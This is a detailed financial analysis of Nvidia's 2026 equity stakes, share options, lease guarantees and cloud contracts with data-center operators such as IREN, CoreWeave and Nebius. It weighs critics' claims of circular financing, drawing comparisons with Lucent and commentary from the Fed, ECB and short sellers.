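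Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, clarified in November that the support would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers were under way. This should reassure Nvidia's shareholders, but it is a smaller change than it sounds, because Nvidia's August filing had already tied the guarantees to the start of each lease. Nvidia expects SB Energy to complete the first phase in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. The guarantees also cover rent and power, although the headline calls them loan guarantees.

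Nvidia has also invested in SB Energy itself. Compute Forecast's *NVIDIA Bets $3B on SB Energy’s IPO Ambitions* put the investment at $3 billion, made while the developer was planning to list its shares.

### Firmus after its failed listing

Nvidia's talks with Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company, are an example of a company seeking private funding when public investors are unwilling to invest. Firmus had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion on the Australian stock exchange at a valuation of about $30 billion, but dropped the plan in October 2026. John Pearce, who manages investments at a large Australian pension fund, said the company "just doesn't have a compelling valuation".

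Nvidia, which already owned part of Firmus, then discussed investing several hundred million dollars more, as Dina reported in *Huang* (2026). Even $1 billion from Nvidia would be less than a fifth of what Firmus had wanted to raise, but it could help attract other investors. In November, The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* reported that deals for Firmus and the British company Nscale depended on Nvidia's willingness to keep investing.

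### The deals compared

The table uses IREN's closing price of $56.85 on May 7 to compare its exercise price with the market.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius | IREN | SB Energy and OpenAI | Firmus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | January | March | May | August | Talks reported in October |
| Amount | $2 billion | $2 billion | Up to $2.1 billion | Up to $105 billion | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
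| Form | New shares | Pre-funded warrants | Five-year option | Guarantee of rent and power payments | Private investment |
| When Nvidia pays | At once | At once | If it exercises the option | If OpenAI defaults | No deal announced |
| Price against market | Probably about 5% below | 1.5% below | 23% above | No shares involved | No market price |
| Capacity target | More than 5 gigawatts by 2030 | More than 5 gigawatts by end of 2030 | Up to 5 gigawatts, no date | 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, starting in fiscal 2029 | Not disclosed |
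| Nvidia as a customer | Must buy unsold capacity, under a $6.3 billion order | No contract announced with the investment | $3.4 billion contract | No, OpenAI is the tenant | Not disclosed |
| What has happened since | Shares fell 15–20% in a week in October; bond yields passed 15% | Shares fell 15–20% in the same week | Shares fell to $14.48 by December 7 | Kress clarified the conditions in November | Outcome still uncertain in November |

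Nvidia announced nearly the same figures for CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN: about $2 billion of investment and 5 gigawatts of capacity each. This makes the deals look like a standard package. Building 5 gigawatts would cost about $170 billion at the costs estimated for IREN's sites, so Nvidia's investment would cover a little over 1 percent of it.

In the first few years, though, $2 billion probably matters more than a comparison with the full $170 billion suggests. A neocloud needs some money of its own before lenders and customers will provide the rest, and $2 billion can cover much of that early need. CoreWeave and Nebius have had that money since the spring, but IREN has had to find it elsewhere.

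### Why Nvidia invests in its customers

Nvidia gives a commercial reason for these deals. In its August filing, it said that a shortage of land, power, buildings or capital could reduce its future revenue. It believes that neoclouds and AI developers have plenty of demand for computing but cannot get long contracts for data centers or borrow at the rates available to the strongest companies. They will buy fewer GPUs if they can't build.

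Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the same argument in October, when he said on CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) reported that he had also described their difficulty in raising capital. CoreWeave's bonds were falling in the same week. Investors can doubt that neoclouds will earn enough to repay their debts even when customers want more computing.

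Parekh said that lenders typically won't finance the full cost of GPUs and data center projects, and that Nvidia's equity helps fill the gap. If lenders cover 90 percent of the cost of GPUs, as they did for IREN at Mackenzie, $2 billion in equity can cover the other 10 percent of a $20 billion purchase. Equity is also safer for a neocloud than more debt because the company does not have to repay it.

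Nvidia expects large cloud companies and other businesses with strong credit to arrange their own land, power and buildings. Companies such as Microsoft have little need for Nvidia to guarantee their rent, so its support goes mainly to customers with a higher risk of default. Nvidia said it would concentrate on exceptional sites and commit itself when it could see customer demand.

Neoclouds also give Nvidia more customers outside the largest technology companies, several of which design their own AI chips. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds and to industrial and other business customers reached $40.3 billion in the quarter to July, up 138 percent from a year earlier. Its sales to the largest cloud and internet companies roughly doubled, to $48.7 billion. The first group includes many businesses besides neoclouds, so the figures do not show how much of the growth came from Nvidia's support for neoclouds.

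The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. Like a central bank, Nvidia supports many borrowers at once, but it also sells them the equipment they spend the money on.

Kress gave a broader explanation in August, saying that Nvidia made strategic commitments "to capitalize on the substantial growth ahead of us", according to Jon Peddie Research. Those commitments included computer memory and factory capacity as well as customers' data centers. Nvidia seems to treat a shortage of powered buildings much like a shortage of memory chips, as something that could limit how many systems it sells. This also explains its stakes in land and power companies. The latest is a minority stake in the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure, Dina reported.

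### How large the investments are

The $4 billion that Nvidia invested in CoreWeave and Nebius is small for a company of its size. Nvidia earned that much revenue about every three days in the quarter to October. In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, seven times its investment in the two companies.

Nvidia's total investments are much larger than its stakes in data-center operators. At the end of July it held $99 billion of equity, including stakes in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and had committed another $25 billion. Nvidia says the $25 billion is for AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, so it excludes Nvidia's option to buy shares in IREN, which is a public company.

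Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity in the six months to July 26, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. That is a large sum even for Nvidia, as the following figures for those six months show.

| Six months to July 26, 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 177.8 |
| Cash from operations | 74.4 |
| Equity purchases | 42.4 |
| Share buybacks and dividends | 45.3 |
| Money raised from new debt | 24.9 |
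| Sales of equity investments | 7.2 |

The equity purchases used 57 percent of the cash from operations. Together with buybacks and dividends, they came to $87.7 billion, more than operations generated. The investments did not put Nvidia in financial difficulty, because it could have avoided borrowing by buying back fewer shares, but they are now large enough to matter to its shareholders.

On July 26, Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities. It also had $47.7 billion of investments in public companies, but it had agreed not to sell most of these investments for the time being. If AI companies ran into trouble, Nvidia's customers might need more help just as its investments in them lost value and its own sales fell.

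Nvidia's equity investments also added $23.7 billion of gains to its reported profit in the six months, about 17 percent of its profit before tax. Such gains can reverse when share prices fall, as those of many neoclouds did in the autumn.

The Information's total of more than $170 billion consists of about $7 billion that Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest directly in AI cloud providers, and $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. It is therefore a different measure from the equity portfolio. Four amounts in Nvidia's filing add up to exactly $164.5 billion.

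| Commitment | Billions of dollars | What Nvidia may have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy guarantees | 105.0 | Part of OpenAI's rent and power if it defaults |
| AI cloud agreements | 36.0 | Neocloud capacity that other customers do not take |
| Data center leases for third parties | 20.0 | Rent, unless Nvidia passes the leases to others |
| Lease guarantees for neoclouds | 3.5 | A neocloud's rent if it defaults |
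| Total | 164.5 | |

The total is a maximum, not a forecast of what Nvidia will spend. The largest item, nearly two-thirds of the total, supports OpenAI, which is a customer of neoclouds rather than a neocloud. The neoclouds have set aside $712 million to cover possible defaults, which partly protects Nvidia against losses on its $3.5 billion of neocloud guarantees.

The $20 billion of leases may be a more immediate risk. Nvidia has signed leases of about 15 years on data centers that it expects to hand over to other companies when the buildings are ready, in fiscal 2028 and 2029. If demand fell before then, Nvidia could have to pay rent on data centers it never planned to use.

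### Whether IREN's option is an exception

Nvidia's option to buy IREN shares is unusual compared with its CoreWeave and Nebius deals, but it obtained similar rights elsewhere at about the same time. Between late April and late July 2026, Nvidia received warrants to buy shares in public companies, with terms of three to five years. Exercising all the warrants would cost $4.8 billion. Nvidia had reported no such warrants in January.

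Nvidia does not name the companies that issued them. IREN's five-year option, which would cost Nvidia at most $2.1 billion, almost certainly accounts for part of the total. The other $2.7 billion must involve at least one more company, which may be a supplier rather than a data center operator.

Nvidia valued all these warrants at $824 million on July 26. IREN's part would be about $360 million if the value were proportional to the purchase cost. The true figure could be quite different, since it depends on each company's share price and conditions.

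The accounting also suggests that Nvidia paid little or no cash for the warrants. Nvidia said it "received" them and would postpone recording most of the benefit, but there would have been no benefit to postpone if it had bought them at full value. IREN may therefore have given Nvidia the option in return for its business and support, which would fit the law firm Davis Polk's description of the option as connected with the cloud contract.

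Nvidia introduced its AI cloud agreements, which typically last six years, in the same quarter. Some give Nvidia a share of revenue only above a set threshold, according to EconoTimes. The $105 billion of guarantees followed in August.

That month, Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, with the aim of raising more than $500 billion for AI data centers over time. The investors would provide the money and judge the risks themselves. Nvidia might promise to cover part of the loss on some projects if the equipment proved to be worth less than expected.

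The IREN option seems to be part of a change in how Nvidia supports data center operators. In January and March, Nvidia paid cash for shares. From May, it relied more on rights and promises under which it might never pay anything, which lets it support many more projects with the same amount of cash.

These arrangements expose Nvidia to different risks. Nvidia would have to pay under the Ohio guarantees if OpenAI failed, and under the AI cloud agreements if neoclouds could not find enough customers. It would pay IREN for shares only if IREN did very well and Nvidia chose to buy. Of these arrangements, the option protects Nvidia the most, but it also gives the operator the least help in a downturn.

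The change is also far from complete, as Nvidia's $3 billion investment in SB Energy and the talks with Firmus show. IREN may have received an option partly because it was a less established cloud company than CoreWeave or Nebius. It earned only $33.6 million from AI computing in the quarter before the deal, and Nvidia had good reason to wait until IREN had installed more GPUs. IREN's weaker position and a change in Nvidia's policy probably both played a part, but they are hard to separate with only three neocloud deals to compare.

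Nvidia may now become more cautious about financing other companies. By mid-November, it had announced Huang's resignation, effective immediately, and Kress had become interim chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Kress was likely to rein in the company's financing and that Huang had already begun to pull back, according to Dina's *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (2026). Nvidia had backed a record 129 venture deals. The Information reported that Kress had earlier tried to limit Nvidia's riskiest bets.

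A more cautious policy would not cancel IREN's cloud contract or its option, but it could rule out the other support the companies were discussing in May. IREN still has to find $6 billion, and its shares are near $14. It would benefit much more now than in May from a cash investment like the one Nvidia made in CoreWeave, but Nvidia is probably less willing to make one.

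## Whether Nvidia is financing its own sales

If Nvidia invests less in data-center operators, some of them will probably buy fewer of its chips. Critics see that as evidence of circular financing, in which a supplier's money helps a customer buy the supplier's products. When Nvidia and IREN announced their partnership, LongPort's *$2.1 Billion Investment in IREN Expands Data Center "Circle of Friends"* linked it to circular financing, citing critics who considered Nvidia's approach self-reinforcing.

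### How circular financing differs from ordinary business

Suppose a chip designer buys $100 million of new shares in a cloud company, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer reports $100 million of sales, but its own cash paid for them. The shares will be worth having if the cloud company finds enough customers; otherwise, the designer has in effect given the chips away.

Some vendor financing exists in many industries (Fortune, 2025), and it is ordinarily a loan. A truck maker might lend a haulage company the price of ten trucks, to be repaid with interest. If the haulage company misses payments, the truck maker must record a loss. A share purchase has no repayment schedule, so a customer's financial trouble can go unnoticed for longer.

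Two companies can buy from each other without either financing the other, if both pay market prices and would have bought anyway. For example, a bank may use a software company's programs while the software company keeps its money at the bank.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a customer would have bought without the seller's financing. Nvidia's cloud contract with IREN looks mostly like two companies buying from each other, because Nvidia gets computing for its money. But IREN would not have ordered these machines without Nvidia's promise to rent them.

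### Where the money goes

Nvidia pays IREN for computing, IREN pays Dell for the machines, and Dell pays Nvidia for the chips and other parts inside them. The companies have not published how much Dell pays Nvidia, but it would be about $1.2 billion if three-quarters of what IREN pays Dell went to Nvidia.

| Payment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to IREN, for computing | $3.4 billion over five years | Contracted, from early 2027 |
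| IREN to Dell, for machines | $1.6 billion | Contracted, due within 30 days of each shipment |
| Dell to Nvidia, for chips and other parts | Perhaps $1.2 billion | Estimate |
| Nvidia to IREN, for shares | Up to $2.1 billion | Conditional, nothing paid |
| Outside lenders and investors to IREN | $11.9 billion in fiscal 2026 | Received, for the whole company |

Nvidia would get some of its money back through product sales, but it would pay out far more. At its average profit margin, making $1.2 billion of products would cost about $300 million. It would also pay $3.4 billion in rent, so its net cost after the sales would be about $2.5 billion. That would be a very expensive way to add $1.2 billion to its sales, so the contract makes sense only if Nvidia wants the computing.

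The timing does make Nvidia's results look better at first, because the company can record about $900 million of gross profit when it sells the chips but pays the rent later.

Unless Nvidia is prepaying, its rent will arrive too late to pay Dell, so IREN must use its own cash, borrow or sell new shares. According to Value The Markets' *IREN Limited's Strategic Shift Towards AI Cloud Infrastructure Amid Major Partnerships*, IREN raised the limit on its open-market sales of new shares to $6 billion, nearly three times what Nvidia's option could bring in.

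Nvidia is helping IREN mainly by promising to rent the machines, which makes lenders more willing to finance them. Lenders would still take the loss if IREN could not run the machines properly and Nvidia stopped paying.

### The option may work in the opposite direction

Nvidia has not bought any IREN shares, though most coverage treats the share option as Nvidia's money flowing to IREN. IREN may have given Nvidia the option as part of the price of Nvidia's chips. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that IREN had recorded the option in the cost of its machines. This would fit Nvidia's accounts, which suggest that it paid little or no cash for such warrants.

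If that is right, IREN is paying its supplier slightly more than the cash price. The full option was worth roughly $900 million in May, or $1,500 for each of the 600,000 GPUs that IREN must deploy for it to vest in full. That is about 2 percent of the $76,000 per GPU that IREN is paying for its Microsoft systems. The cost would appear in IREN's results as higher depreciation, not as lower revenue from Nvidia.

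The share option is close to the reverse of circular financing, in which a supplier usually gives a customer money and the customer returns it by buying the supplier's products. IREN has given Nvidia a valuable option and received no cash for it. Nvidia would finance IREN through the option only if Nvidia later exercised it.

### How much hardware Nvidia's payments could cover

Nvidia's payments would cover only 2 to 3 percent of what IREN will probably spend on computing equipment in the fiscal year to June 2027. Nvidia would pay at most about $340 million that year, even if the full service started on January 1. IREN will probably spend $12 billion to $20 billion, depending on whether it keeps to its August forecast or delays some purchases.

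Over five years, IREN would have about $2.8 billion left from the contract after running costs of roughly $600 million. The table compares that amount with three measures of IREN's hardware spending, before interest.

| Computing equipment | Cost | Share the Nvidia contract could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Dell machines for Nvidia's service | $1.6 billion | All of it |
| Machines for Nvidia, Microsoft and the Mackenzie site | $10.1 billion | 28% |
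| Equipment for the full 5-gigawatt plan | About $113 billion | 2.5% |

The 28 percent figure overstates Nvidia's contribution to machines for other customers, because IREN needs $1.6 billion of the money for the Dell order and about $300 million for interest. That leaves around $900 million before tax and overheads. If Nvidia also paid the full $2.1 billion for shares, the contract and the option together would cover only just over 4 percent of the cost of equipment for 5 gigawatts.

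Nvidia is therefore paying for its own part of Childress and for very little else at IREN. The rest depends on Microsoft and IREN's other customers, and on its lenders and shareholders.

### Whether demand is smaller than it looks

The critics' case became prominent in September 2025, when Nvidia announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Fortune reported at the time that some analysts worried about Nvidia investing in or lending to its own customers. Two months later, Shanaka Anslem Perera published an online essay accusing the AI industry of a $610 billion fraud. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued on X that real final demand was very small and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers.

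The argument is that when a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its product, the sale may show only that the supplier was willing to spend, not that anybody wants the product. Other companies then see sales rising and build more factories and data centers, although the final users may never appear.

Officials have also raised this concern. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, wrote in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The International Monetary Fund has counted 14 deals that led to $1.4 trillion of circular orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. That averages $100 billion per deal, about 30 times the size of Nvidia's contract with IREN.

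Most of IREN's demand comes from companies other than Nvidia, which accounts for $3.4 billion of the $20.3 billion backlog. Nvidia plans to use the computing for its own models and research, so the GPUs serving its contract have a final customer. However, that customer is also the supplier and could cut its research budget if chip sales fell.

Microsoft accounts for nearly half of the backlog, and it does not need Nvidia's money to pay. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said in November that Microsoft had asked for the network change that delayed its buildings, so that they could serve the latest AI models, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). That request suggests Microsoft expects to use the machines.

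The remaining $7.2 billion is harder to judge because it comes from AI developers, laboratories and companies that resell computing, and Nvidia has invested in many such businesses. Some of them may be paying IREN partly with money from Nvidia. Even if all of them were, they and Nvidia together would account for just over half of the backlog, and the true share is probably much lower.

Prices are also evidence against the idea that demand at IREN is mostly artificial. Rents for computing have roughly doubled since the Microsoft contract, and one customer has agreed to prepay about 90 percent of the cost of its chips. But high rents show only that customers want computing today. Many AI developers pay for it with investors' money, and their demand could fall quickly if those investors lost confidence.

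### How the risks are connected

Critics also worry that trouble at one company Nvidia has invested in could spread to the others. Nvidia has made at least 293 deals since 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). On September 30 it held more than $48 billion of shares in eight public companies, mostly partners that buy its products. If one of them failed, investors might sell shares in the rest, which would then find it harder to raise money for chips.

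The Federal Reserve examined these connections in its November 2026 report on financial stability. It found that seven large companies, including Nvidia, have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The rest is for contracts that require a company to pay whether or not it uses a service, and for guarantees of equipment's future value.

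According to 樊's (2026) account of the Fed report, *美联储重磅报告*, GPU makers often give lenders guarantees of the second kind and also invest in the borrower. Suppose a lender accepts a $100 GPU as security because its maker promises it will be worth at least $40 in three years. If it is then worth only $15, the maker owes $25. The maker will probably have to pay at the worst time, because used GPUs lose value fastest when demand for new ones is also weak.

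The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed cautioned against comparing it directly with debt. Many of the commitments are also for buildings and services that the companies will use. But outsiders cannot easily see who would lose money in a downturn. Fed governor Michael Barr said this can make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

IREN's connections to other companies go beyond its contracts with Nvidia. Its shares fell with CoreWeave's and Nebius's in October, although the three companies have different customers and debts. Investors seemed to be selling neoclouds as a group. A loss of confidence in CoreWeave could therefore raise IREN's borrowing costs even if every GPU at Childress were working.

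Nvidia's and Microsoft's credit protects IREN from some of this. IREN's finance chief said in November that payments from AAA-rated Microsoft were helping it borrow for data centers, 金融界 reported. *Nvidia's circular AI financing* (Mark, 2026) reported that the rating agency S&P had put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a downgrade. Mark's investment blog is a weak source for such important news, but a serious downgrade would make Nvidia's promise to pay rent less useful to IREN as loan security.

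The neoclouds' limited cash may explain these arrangements better than any wish by Nvidia to inflate its sales. IO Fund's *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* noted that neoclouds have neither the cash reserves nor the cash flow of the largest technology companies.

### What a fall in demand would cost Nvidia

If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, as any chip supplier would. Its shares in customers would also lose value, and it would still have to pay for computing it had agreed to rent.

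IREN alone could not hurt Nvidia much. If IREN stopped buying equipment, Nvidia might lose $9 billion to $15 billion of sales a year, about 3 to 4 percent of its revenue at the February-to-July pace. Nvidia can let its share option lapse. If computing rents fell to half of what Nvidia pays IREN, Nvidia would be overpaying by $340 million a year, less than nine hours of its revenue.

The danger to Nvidia is that many customers could get into financial trouble at the same time. In a severe downturn, the payments due under its $164.5 billion of guarantees and similar commitments could rise while its sales fell.

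In a downturn, IREN would struggle to finance new sites, but Nvidia would still owe it rent for the existing one. The payments from Nvidia and Microsoft should be the most dependable part of IREN's expected income, provided that IREN delivers and neither customer can end its contract cheaply.

### The comparison with telecom lending in 2000

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom-equipment makers of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little money, so equipment makers lent it to them. Lucent, then the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8 billion of loans and guarantees by 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one borrower, Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

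Lucent lost the customers and much of the money it had lent them. Its revenue fell 69 percent, from a peak of $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002 (Tunguz, 2025, *Circular Financing*). The collapse in orders did far more damage than the bad loans alone could have, because even healthy phone companies stopped buying once they had too much capacity.

Nvidia's commitments are larger than Lucent's, even relative to revenue. Lucent's $8 billion was about 21 percent of its peak annual revenue, while Nvidia's $164.5 billion is about 46 percent of its annualized revenue for February to July 2026. But nearly two-thirds of Nvidia's total is for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, where Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia also generated $74.4 billion of cash from its operations in those six months, so it could absorb much larger losses than Lucent could.

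Tunguz, a venture capital investor, found the similarities between the two companies striking but thought the differences mattered. The Fed's view was also mixed. According to 樊, it expects AI investment to soon outpace the 1990s telecom boom, but it noted that the largest cloud companies had been able to fund much of their building from their own cash flow, at least until this year.

Like Lucent's customers, IREN is a fairly small company building very quickly with money from investors and lenders. But Nvidia has not announced any loan to it. If IREN failed, the direct losses would fall mainly on its shareholders, the holders of its convertible notes and lenders such as Blue Owl. Nvidia would lose future chip sales and might have to find another place for its research computing.

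GPUs also lose value much faster than fiber-optic cable, which can remain useful for decades. Burry has criticized AI companies for overestimating how long their chips will last. If IREN had to spread the cost of its Microsoft hardware over three years instead of five, annual depreciation would rise from $1.16 billion to $1.93 billion. That is almost exactly what Microsoft pays each year, so almost nothing would be left for electricity or interest. The Microsoft contract lasts five years, so the risk is greater for IREN's shorter contracts. For now, rising rents for older chips are evidence against Burry's view.

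### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered its critics in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts in November 2025. The company rejected comparisons with Enron and Lucent and denied using vendor financing to boost its sales, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Nvidia also responded to claims in Perera's essay that unsold chips were piling up and customers could not pay, The American Bazaar reported.

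Nvidia said in a memo that it did not rely on vendor financing or use special-purpose vehicles, the separate companies in which Enron hid debt. It added that it had disclosed only one guarantee, according to The Deep Dive's *Nvidia Answers Michael Burry’s Claims With Detailed Accounting*. The Deep Dive thought the memo weakened the accusation of fraud but did not answer Burry's criticism of depreciation.

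Burry called the memo "disingenuous" and said Nvidia had answered a charge he was not making. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco," he wrote, quoted in Briefly's *No, Nvidia is Not Enron*. During the dot-com boom, Cisco made real networking equipment for real customers, who bought far more than they needed. Jim Chanos, another short seller, was also unconvinced. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* mocked Nvidia for using thousands of words to explain why nobody should be concerned.

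Nvidia is right that investing in customers is not fraud, especially when it discloses the investments. But its claim to have only one guarantee is out of date. By August 2026 it had promised up to $108.5 billion in guarantees for OpenAI's campus and for neoclouds' leases. These guarantees help customers pay for buildings that will hold Nvidia's chips, though they are not loans.

Nvidia now seems less certain about these deals. According to Uberti and colleagues, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company was proud of supporting the industry but had "a lot of work" to do to understand whether these were the right types of investments.

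The accusation that Nvidia is financing its own sales is much stronger for the Ohio campus, or for Nvidia's share purchases in CoreWeave and Nebius, than for IREN. Nvidia has not supplied the money for IREN's expansion, though it is a large customer and its name probably helps IREN raise money.

### Competition questions

A supplier that owns stakes in some of its customers could also favor them over their rivals. When chips are scarce, for instance, Nvidia could deliver in March to a neocloud it partly owns and make a competitor wait until September. The competitor might lose customers even if it had offered the same price for the chips.

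Competition authorities were interested in these questions two years before the IREN deal. In June 2024, the French authority named Nvidia's investments in AI cloud providers such as CoreWeave as a concern. Later that year, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers that used only its technology or bought complete systems from it. Neither inquiry concerned IREN, and the later work by the Fed and the ECB is about financial stability, not competition.

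IREN has not announced any guaranteed supply of chips or any promise to buy only from Nvidia, and it can still install other companies' chips. OpenAI's Ohio campus raises a clearer competition question because it must use Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions.

Regulators often object when a supplier pays customers to stay loyal, for example with a rebate that grows as they buy more. The share option has roughly the opposite effect, because each Nvidia GPU that IREN deploys gives Nvidia the right to more IREN shares, a cost IREN would avoid with a rival's chips. That cost is about 2 percent of the price of a GPU, so it is unlikely to influence what IREN buys.
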